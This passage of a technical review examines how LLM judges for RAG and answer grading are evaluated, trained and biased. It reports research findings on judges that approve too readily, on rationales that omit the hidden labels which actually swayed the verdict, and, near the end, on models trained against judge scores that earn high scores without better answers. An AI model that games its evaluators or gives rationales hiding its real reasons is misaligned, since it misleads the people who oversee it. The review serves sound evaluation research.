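In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), each judge read the details of a denied request and a model's explanation of the denial. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, but these ratings were a poor guide to whether the advice would work. The judges also rated whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. These ratings separated good advice from bad almost perfectly for GPT-6 Luna (0.97, where 0.5 is chance) and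 well for Gemma 4 31B (0.92), but not for Qwen 3.8 27B (0.67).

For a RAG judge, the equivalent would be to ask which passage gives the refund date instead of whether the explanation is sound. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which concerns medical answers, takes a similar approach by giving the judge the question, one claim and the quotation cited for it, with the instruction that only the quotation counts as evidence. Claim-by-claim checking can work the same way if the judge sees the claims without the argument that connected them.

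Requiring a judge to quote its evidence does not by itself stop it from relying on irrelevant text. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the evidence for 300 claims with text written for other claims, so a judge should nearly always have declined to decide. A plain judge with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 claims. A more elaborate system built on the same model, which had to find an acceptable quotation before giving a verdict, reached one on 38 because it accepted irrelevant quotations as evidence.

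### Grading the same answers with and without explanations

A team can measure the effect on its own judge with the labelled answers it already has:

1. Choose about 100 good and 100 bad answers for which the system also wrote an explanation. The bad ones should include mistakes that the system made naturally, with the explanations it gave for them.
2. Separate each answer from its explanation. The answer must keep every claim that the user might act on, because cutting a false claim would turn a bad answer into a good one.
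3. Have the judge grade each answer twice with the same passages and rubric, once alone and once with its explanation. Use a separate call each time so that it can't see its earlier verdict.
4. Grade the answers alone a second time to see how many verdicts change by chance.
5. Count the changes separately for good and bad answers.

Suppose the results are:

| | Passed, answer only | Passed, with explanation | Changed to pass | Changed to fail |
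|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bad answers | 20 | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 100 good answers | 90 | 95 | 7 | 2 |

If explanations made no difference, a split as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur only about 1% of the time. Accuracy fell only from 85% to 81.5%, but the false acceptance rate rose from 20% to 32%. Discrimination stayed at 2.1, while the threshold dropped from −0.22 to −0.59. This means the explanations made this judge more lenient without helping it tell good answers from bad, so the team should leave them out.

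If discrimination had risen, the explanations might be worth keeping, perhaps with a stricter pass mark. The team would then need to measure the judge's error rates with explanations included, and again whenever the answering model or its style of explanation changed.

Two further versions help to find the cause. In one, the team replaces the explanation with filler of the same length, because Soumik found that some judges favour longer text. In the other, the team keeps the explanation but swaps the passages for ones about a different subject. Claims about the shop's refund policy should fail, so if any pass, the judge is relying on the explanation or its own memory. The team also runs this version without the explanation to find out which.

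Users may read the explanation too, so the team should check it. It can extract the claims in the explanation and check each one against the passages in a separate call, keeping the results out of the verdict on the answer. When comparing two systems, the team should remove the explanations from both, because otherwise the system that gives more explanation may win without giving better answers.

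## Training a small judge without teaching it to approve

A judge can also pick up a habit of approval in training, before anybody shows it a persuasive explanation. Agand claims that, in general, training judges on fluent rationales rather than accurate verdicts leads to sycophancy. Sycophancy here means passing answers out of habit, though Agand also uses the word for failing every answer. Agand cites Sharma and colleagues in support, but their work is about models that defer to users and doesn't test the effect of training a judge to write rationales.

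Agand's own evidence is a single case, the small judge of financial answers whose speed an earlier section discussed. The case deserves close study because Agand proposes a specific cause and a remedy, and because anyone who trains a judge on verdicts with rationales could have the same problem.

### A fluent judge that passed nearly everything

The judge reads a question, passages from company accounts, the answer, and the Python calculation behind it. It gives one of three verdicts: "Found" if the passages support the answer, "Fake" if they don't, and "General" if the answer is a basic truth of finance that needs no passage. Each training example contains the correct verdict followed by a rationale of about 150 tokens, and the model learns to predict this text one token at a time.

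With ordinary training software, the model soon became good at predicting the text but stayed bad at telling sound answers from sabotaged copies. It usually output "Found", then a fluent, generic analysis.

Agand calls the cause "loss dilution". The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For each token it is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a confident mistake has a high loss. Ordinary training averages this over the whole reply:

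loss = (loss on the verdict + losses on the 150 rationale tokens) / 151

The verdict therefore has 1/151 of the weight, or about 0.7%. A model could greatly lower the average by learning to write like a financial analyst, without learning to judge. To correct this, Agand counts the verdict 50 times, which raises its weight to 50 / (50 + 150) = 25%. Elsewhere in the paper, Agand gives the rationale's length as about 278 tokens. At that length, the weight would rise from 0.4% to 15%.

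### Why 0.7% of the loss can still teach a judge

These percentages assume that every token contributes equally to the loss, but the tokens in a rationale are often easy to predict. Suppose the 150 rationale tokens have an average loss of 0.3 and the model gives the correct verdict a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. The verdict then accounts for 0.69 / (0.69 + 45) = 1.5% of the total loss. If the model gives the correct verdict a probability of only 1%, the verdict's loss is 4.6 and its share is 9%. The share also tends to grow during training, because the loss on the rationales falls as the model learns their style.

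The size of a loss also isn't the same as its effect on the model. Training nudges the model's internal score for the correct token upwards, and the strength of the nudge is 1 − p. When p falls from 10% to 1%, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but the nudge grows only from 0.90 to 0.99. Nudges from different tokens can also reinforce or cancel each other. AdamW, the standard method that Agand used to update the model, adjusts its steps to the recent size of the nudges, so dividing everything by 151 makes little difference by itself.

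A small share of the loss is therefore a good reason to expect slow learning, but it doesn't prove that the judge cannot learn. Agand doesn't report how far the verdict tokens and the rationale tokens each moved the model, which would be more direct evidence.

The mix of good and bad answers in the training data could also teach a judge to approve too readily. A model that can't tell good answers from bad gets the lowest loss by giving each verdict a probability equal to its frequency. If 90% of the training answers are sound, it will give "Found" a probability of 90% every time, and so pass everything. Putting more weight on the verdict doesn't help, because it multiplies the loss on good and bad answers alike. Agand says that training on real collections of errors, where one verdict dominates, produced such a judge, but gives no figures.

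### Sabotaged twins and a heavier verdict

Agand's training set is almost balanced, with 3,421 sound answers, 3,153 bad ones and 99 of the "General" kind. Many of the bad answers are sabotaged twins of sound ones. A program makes the changes, because Agand found that language models asked to invent errors tend to produce obvious ones. These are the main types:

| Sabotage | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong input to a calculation | The passage gives revenue of $100 million and costs of $80 million, but the calculation is 150 − 80 |
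| Neighbouring cell in a table | The answer gives the figure for 2023 when the question is about 2022 |
| Changed question | The question now asks about 2020, while the passages and answer still concern 2021 |
| Swapped passages | The passages come from an unrelated document |
| Wrong unit or name | "Millions" becomes "billions", or a subsidiary's revenue goes to its parent |

Each twin shares almost all its wording with the original, so the judge can't tell them apart by style and has to find the detail that differs. GPT-4o checked the sabotaged answers, because a random change can leave an answer correct. Agand also kept each original and its twins in the same split of the data, so that no test document appeared in training.

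The "General" examples originally had no passages, so the judge could have learned another shortcut, choosing "General" whenever passages were missing. To prevent this, Agand added irrelevant passages to those examples.

Since the verdict comes first, the rationale can't help the judge decide. Agand argues that learning to explain the verdict still helps, because the model has to work out the reason for a verdict to continue the text. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with the theory of loss dilution, in which the same rationale tokens outweigh the verdict in the training loss.

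A weight of 50 made training unstable, and the judge swung between answering "Fake" every time and answering "Found" every time. Agand therefore capped the weighted loss at 250. A "Found" or "Fake" verdict reaches the cap when its unweighted loss is 5, which happens when the model gives the correct verdict a probability of e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. As the formula is written, the loss is flat above the cap, so the model learns nothing from its most confident mistakes until other examples have made it less sure.

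With the cap in place, the judge began to choose "General" too often, so Agand reduced the weight of that verdict to 10. Agand also computed the loss in slices of 512 tokens, which saves memory without changing what the judge learns.

### Results on 228 pairs

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the judge passes the sound answer and fails its sabotaged twin. Guessing gives 25% and passing everything gives 0%. These are the results on the test set:

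| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 5.3% | 93.0% |
| Naturally occurring errors caught | 2.1% | 83.6% |
| Sound answers failed | 2.5% | 18.5% |

The improvement is very large. It also extends to errors the sabotage program did not create, so the judge learned more than the patterns in that program's errors.

However, the model already approved almost everything before it was trained on Agand's rationales. At that point, it had been through general training in following instructions. The rationales can't have created this tendency, though they may have made it harder to remove.

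Because of its false alarms, this judge would work better as a first filter, with a stronger judge or a person rechecking the answers it fails. Most of the false alarms must have come from sound answers that had no sabotaged twin, because getting a pair right requires passing the sound original, and the judge did that in at least 93% of pairs. Those answers are probably closer to what it would be used on. If 90 of 100 answers are good, the judge will fail about 17 good answers and 8 bad ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections will be mistakes.

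### The comparison with larger models

Agand also compared the judge with larger models on 46 of the pairs:

| Judge | Token limit | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agand's trained judge | 1 | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 71.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 100 | 39.1% |
| The same small model, untrained | 1 | 8.7% |

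The small judge got 42 pairs right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 37, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if Gemini was never right where the small judge was wrong, two equally good judges would split five disagreements 5 to 0, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The small judge's lead over the other models is less likely to be due to chance, but the test conditions favoured the small judge. It had been trained to answer in one token on exactly these kinds of sabotage, while models that normally reason at length had at most 100 tokens, and some ran out before giving a verdict.

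The small judge caught 6 of 8 cases of one kind of sabotage, while most of the larger models caught one or none. Agand's example is replacing "operating income" with "operating profit". Many companies use these terms interchangeably, so a model that passes such an answer may differ from the label without having missed an error.

The test shows that a model with 3 billion parameters can learn a narrow checking task well enough to compete with much larger models that must answer without reasoning first. It leaves open how the small judge compares with a frontier judge that is free to reason.

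### What the ablations leave open

An ablation adds or removes one part of a method at a time to find out which parts matter. Agand compared several versions of the training early on, at a point where even the best had a flip rate of only 36.3%:

| Version | Sound answers passed | Bad answers caught | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 89.4% | 19.2% | 11.5% |
| Verdict weighted by 50 | 65.7% | 58.1% | 29.5% |
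| Cap added | 73.9% | 29.9% | 22.9% |
| Weight of "General" cut to 10 | 63.7% | 45.2% | 32.5% |
| Prompt revised | 77.7% | 43.3% | 36.3% |

Weighting the verdict tripled the share of bad answers that the judge caught, but the judge also failed many more sound ones. Its score on the last section's measure of discrimination rose from about 0.38 to 0.61, so it became better at telling sound answers from bad ones as well as stricter. This is the best evidence for loss dilution. But Agand also reports that the run without a cap crashed before its tenth step, which is hard to reconcile with the scores given for that run in this comparison.

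The judge trained with ordinary loss is evidence against the general claim that training on rationales makes a judge more inclined to approve. It caught 19.2% of bad answers and had a flip rate of 11.5%, compared with 5.3% for the untrained model. The two flip rates probably come from different parts of the data, because the "General" scores in the ablation match the 14 such examples in the validation set rather than the 10 in the test set. Even so, training on rationales seems to have made the judge less inclined to approve, though much too slowly.

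We also can't tell whether the ordinary loss would have caught up, because Agand reports no final result for it. The full method rose from 36.3% to 93.0% between this point and the end of training.

The comparison that matters most for the claim is missing. Agand never trained a judge on the verdicts alone. A team with the same data could settle the question by training four judges until each stops improving:

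| Training text | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | Whether the judge needs rationales at all |
| Verdict, then rationale, ordinary loss | Whether rationales weaken the verdict |
| Verdict, then rationale, weighted verdict | Whether extra weight repairs the damage |
| Rationale, then verdict | Whether reasoning first is worth the delay |

If the judge trained only on verdicts did no better than the second judge, loss dilution would not explain the result. The team should compare the judges' false acceptance and false rejection rates, using naturally occurring errors.

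In a smaller experiment, the flip rate was 36% when the prompt repeated the question and answer after the passages, just before the verdict, and 21% when it did not. The repetition adds a few hundred tokens at most, so it is worth trying with any judge that reads long passages.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against a general ban on rationales. They trained judges to compare two replies by listing reasons and then picking the better reply. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole judgments and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

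Human experts had explained their preferences, so the experimenters could check whether the judge gave the same reasons. In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called "Tips". The experts' reasons include that one reply breaks the limit and never names the product. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the right reply, but o3 matched three of the experts' four reasons and o3-mini matched none, praising the winning reply's emoji and layout instead.

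One version of the training rewarded the judge only for a correct verdict. Another multiplied that reward by a score for the reasons. Suppose the human list has four reasons, and the first and third on the judge's list match it. The score is the precision at each match, added up and divided by four: (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. The judge earns 0.42 if its verdict is right and nothing if its verdict is wrong. These are the results for the larger of the two judges, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, with the share of human reasons it recovered:

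| Training reward | Human reasons recovered | Accuracy, RM-Bench | Accuracy, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25% | not reported | not reported |
| Verdict only | 21% | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Verdict × reasons | 37% | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse. The share that cited specific evidence fell from 93.6% to 45.4%, and the judge more often gave vague ones such as "Response B is more detailed". The preprint of *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also reports that the share of reasons praising one reply without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the reasons too nearly eliminated this and made the verdicts more accurate.

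This conflicts with Agand's result less than it seems to. Agand's judge learned to copy the wording of rationales, while these judges were rewarded for finding particular faults. They also wrote their reasons before the verdict, so better reasons could lead to better verdicts. And because the rewards were multiplied, a judge got no reward for good reasons if its verdict was wrong. Under Agand's ordinary loss, a judge that gave the wrong verdict could still do well on the other 150 tokens.

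Two further experiments support this reading. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that conflicted with its reasons. When they added the two rewards, the reasons and the verdict conflicted in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% when they multiplied them. A judge seems to do poorly on whichever part of its output it can get wrong without losing much reward.

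The method depends on good reasons from people, which are expensive to collect. It also hasn't been tried on retrieved passages, where a natural equivalent would be to reward the judge for identifying the unsupported claim.

### Training a RAG judge without human verdicts

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Zeval*, trained judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters to check answers against passages, without any human labels. They had a model write four answers to each question, relying on the passages to different degrees. For every possible next token, they combined the score the model gave with the passages and the score it gave without them:

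combined score = (1 + α) × score with passages − α × score without passages

When α is 0, the model uses the passages normally. At −0.5 it gives the two scores equal weight, at −1 it answers purely from memory, and at −1.4 it steers away from what the passages favour. The four answers should therefore run from most to least faithful, and the judge has to put them in that order.

The judge scores each answer claim by claim, as RAGAS does, and quotes its evidence. It earns 1 point if the scores put all the answers in the right order, plus up to half a point if its quotations match the passages word for word. The quotations earn nothing if the order is wrong, so, as with the multiplied reward above, good evidence can't make up for a bad judgment.

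The test was the same set of 50 questions on which Es and colleagues tried out RAGAS. These are the shares of pairs in which each judge preferred the more faithful answer, counting a tie as half:

| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, trained | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o, same prompt, not trained | 97.0% |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o | 94.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, not trained | 93.0% |
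| Counting shared words (ROUGE-L) | 90.0% |
| 72-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate examples | 82.8% |

The trained judge beat GPT-4o by only about one pair in 50, and a method that only counts shared words scored 90%, so the test can't distinguish between good judges. The test also closely resembles the training, because one answer in each pair came from a model that had the source and the other from a model that didn't. The weak result for imitation is consistent with Agand's worry about training judges to copy text, but a single baseline is limited evidence.

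The reward also has a flaw when both answers are fully supported. It requires the first answer to score higher than the second, so an accurate judge that scores them equally gets no reward, while a judge that wrongly finds fault with the second gets the full point. A team that uses this method should leave out such pairs or count equal scores as correct.

*Judge as A Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, ConsJudge. The judge sees a question, its reference answer and several candidate answers, and picks the best and worst candidates. It does this eight times, using different combinations of four criteria, including completeness and freedom from invented facts. Software then measures how similar each written judgment is to the others. The most similar judgment becomes the example to follow, and the least similar becomes the example to avoid.

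To test the judge, they used its choices to train RAG systems and then measured the quality of those systems' answers. These are the average scores over six sets of questions:

| Answering model and judge | Untrained judge | Judge trained to imitate a larger model | ConsJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM 2.4B, judged by Llama 3 8B | 60.84 | 60.64 | 61.04 |
| MiniCPM 2.4B, judged by Qwen2.5 14B | 60.72 | 60.23 | 61.49 |
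| Llama 3 8B, judged by Llama 3 8B | 63.63 | 64.20 | 65.69 |

ConsJudge did best in all three setups, though by only 0.2 points in one. Copying a larger model's judgments made the results slightly worse in two of the three. These scores measure the answering systems rather than the judge, so they don't show the judge's false acceptance rate.

Agreement between judgments doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The comparison covers the whole text of each judgment, so it could favor a bland rationale that resembles the others over a specific one that describes a real error.

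Judges can also give only a score, with no rationale, as the RAGferee models do. A team that needs only a pass or fail then doesn't have to balance the verdict against the rationale.

### Whether a rationale shows why the judge decided

A team might still want rationales to understand the judge's mistakes, but a rationale can be convincing without describing what produced the verdict. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested this in *The Silent Judge* by adding irrelevant labels to pairs of answers, such as a note that one was written in 1950 and the other in 2025. They then swapped the labels and left the answers unchanged.

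On 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 58% and 42%. GPT-4o also picked the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled as written by an expert and the other as of unknown origin, but 44% when the labels were swapped. Both judges' rationales cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label.

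Both judges, like Agand's, gave the verdict before the reason, so the reason could not have led to the verdict. The labels may have changed more individual verdicts than these figures suggest, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A RAG judge's prompt should leave out authors' names and model names. Dates are harder to leave out, because a passage's date sometimes matters to the answer.

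*Faithful or Fabricated* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examined how labels affect judges' rationales. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries, most of which were paraphrases with the same content. The experimenters gave each summary a false label for the kind of system that had written it, and later revealed the true label. With an ordinary prompt, the judges then changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts.

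The remedy was to have the judge first quote its evidence in notes, lock those notes against later changes, and have it score the summaries from the notes alone. It then changed only 5% to 22% of its verdicts. Part of the improvement comes from judges declaring more ties. With the ordinary prompt they almost never declared one, while with locked notes they did so for 82% to 94% of equal pairs, and a judge has less reason to change a verdict when it has correctly found no difference.

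Locked notes also helped when one summary contained padding. With them, the judges echoed the padding in their rationales, for example by praising extra detail, in 15% to 26% of cases, compared with 30% to 55% under the ordinary prompt. Asking the judges to consider criteria such as accuracy and completeness without locking any evidence raised the rate to between 48% and 70%. More reasoning gave them more opportunities to justify a preference unrelated to the evidence.

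Tapwal and colleagues also report that rationales changed greatly even when the verdict didn't, with a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their formula, two rationales that far apart would have nearly opposite meanings, which is implausible for texts about the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of rationales that changed, not the size of the change. The study gives no confidence intervals and covers only small models, so the gains from locked notes need to be replicated with a stronger judge on RAG answers.

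A team can still use rationales as suggestions about where to look. Software can check whether a quotation appears in the passages, and a person can check whether it supports the claim. To find out whether the judge relied on the quotation, the team can delete the quoted sentence from the passages and run the judge again. If the judge still passes the claim when no other sentence supports it, the rationale didn't give the real reason.

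### When the answering model changes

A trained judge learns from the answers of particular models, and those models go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models in three ways to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from a pair. Some judges learned from solutions by older, weaker models and others from solutions by newer, stronger ones.

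| Comparison | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Judge trained on older answers: newer answers instead of older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Newer answers: judge trained on newer answers instead of older ones | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Older answers: judge trained on newer answers instead of older ones | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| Questions not seen in training instead of questions seen in training | −10.2 to +0.6 |

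The losses in the first row could partly reflect difficulty, since a strong model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot. The second row is better evidence that judges become outdated, because it compares two judges on the same answers. Retraining helped in all nine cases, with little loss of performance on older answers.

Further training an older judge can sometimes replace training a new one from scratch. When Singh and colleagues gave the three older judges some further training on newer answers, two came within a point of judges trained only on newer answers. The third was still 3.3 points behind.

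The drop on unseen questions matters even more for a RAG judge, which grades answers to new questions every day. If the test set contains questions from the training set, even if the answers are new, the judge will look better than it is. Agand's rule of keeping related examples together prevents this.

These results come from pairs of maths solutions, so the effect sizes may not carry over to judging faithfulness. A team must remeasure any judge's error rates when the answering model changes, but fixing a trained judge may also require collecting new training data.

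### Using a judge's scores to train the answering model

Some teams also use the judge to train the system it grades, as in the tests of ConsJudge. Training then rewards answers that the judge scores highly, whether or not they are better. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained this way can earn high scores, even from judges not used in its training, without giving better answers.

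The team therefore needs people, not just a second judge, to grade a fresh sample of answers from the trained system without seeing the judge's scores. It should compare these grades with human grades for the system before training. The same check is useful after weeks of adjusting prompts to raise a judge's score, since the team may have selected for flaws the judge misses. If the judge's score has risen but the human grades haven't, the team should keep the old system.
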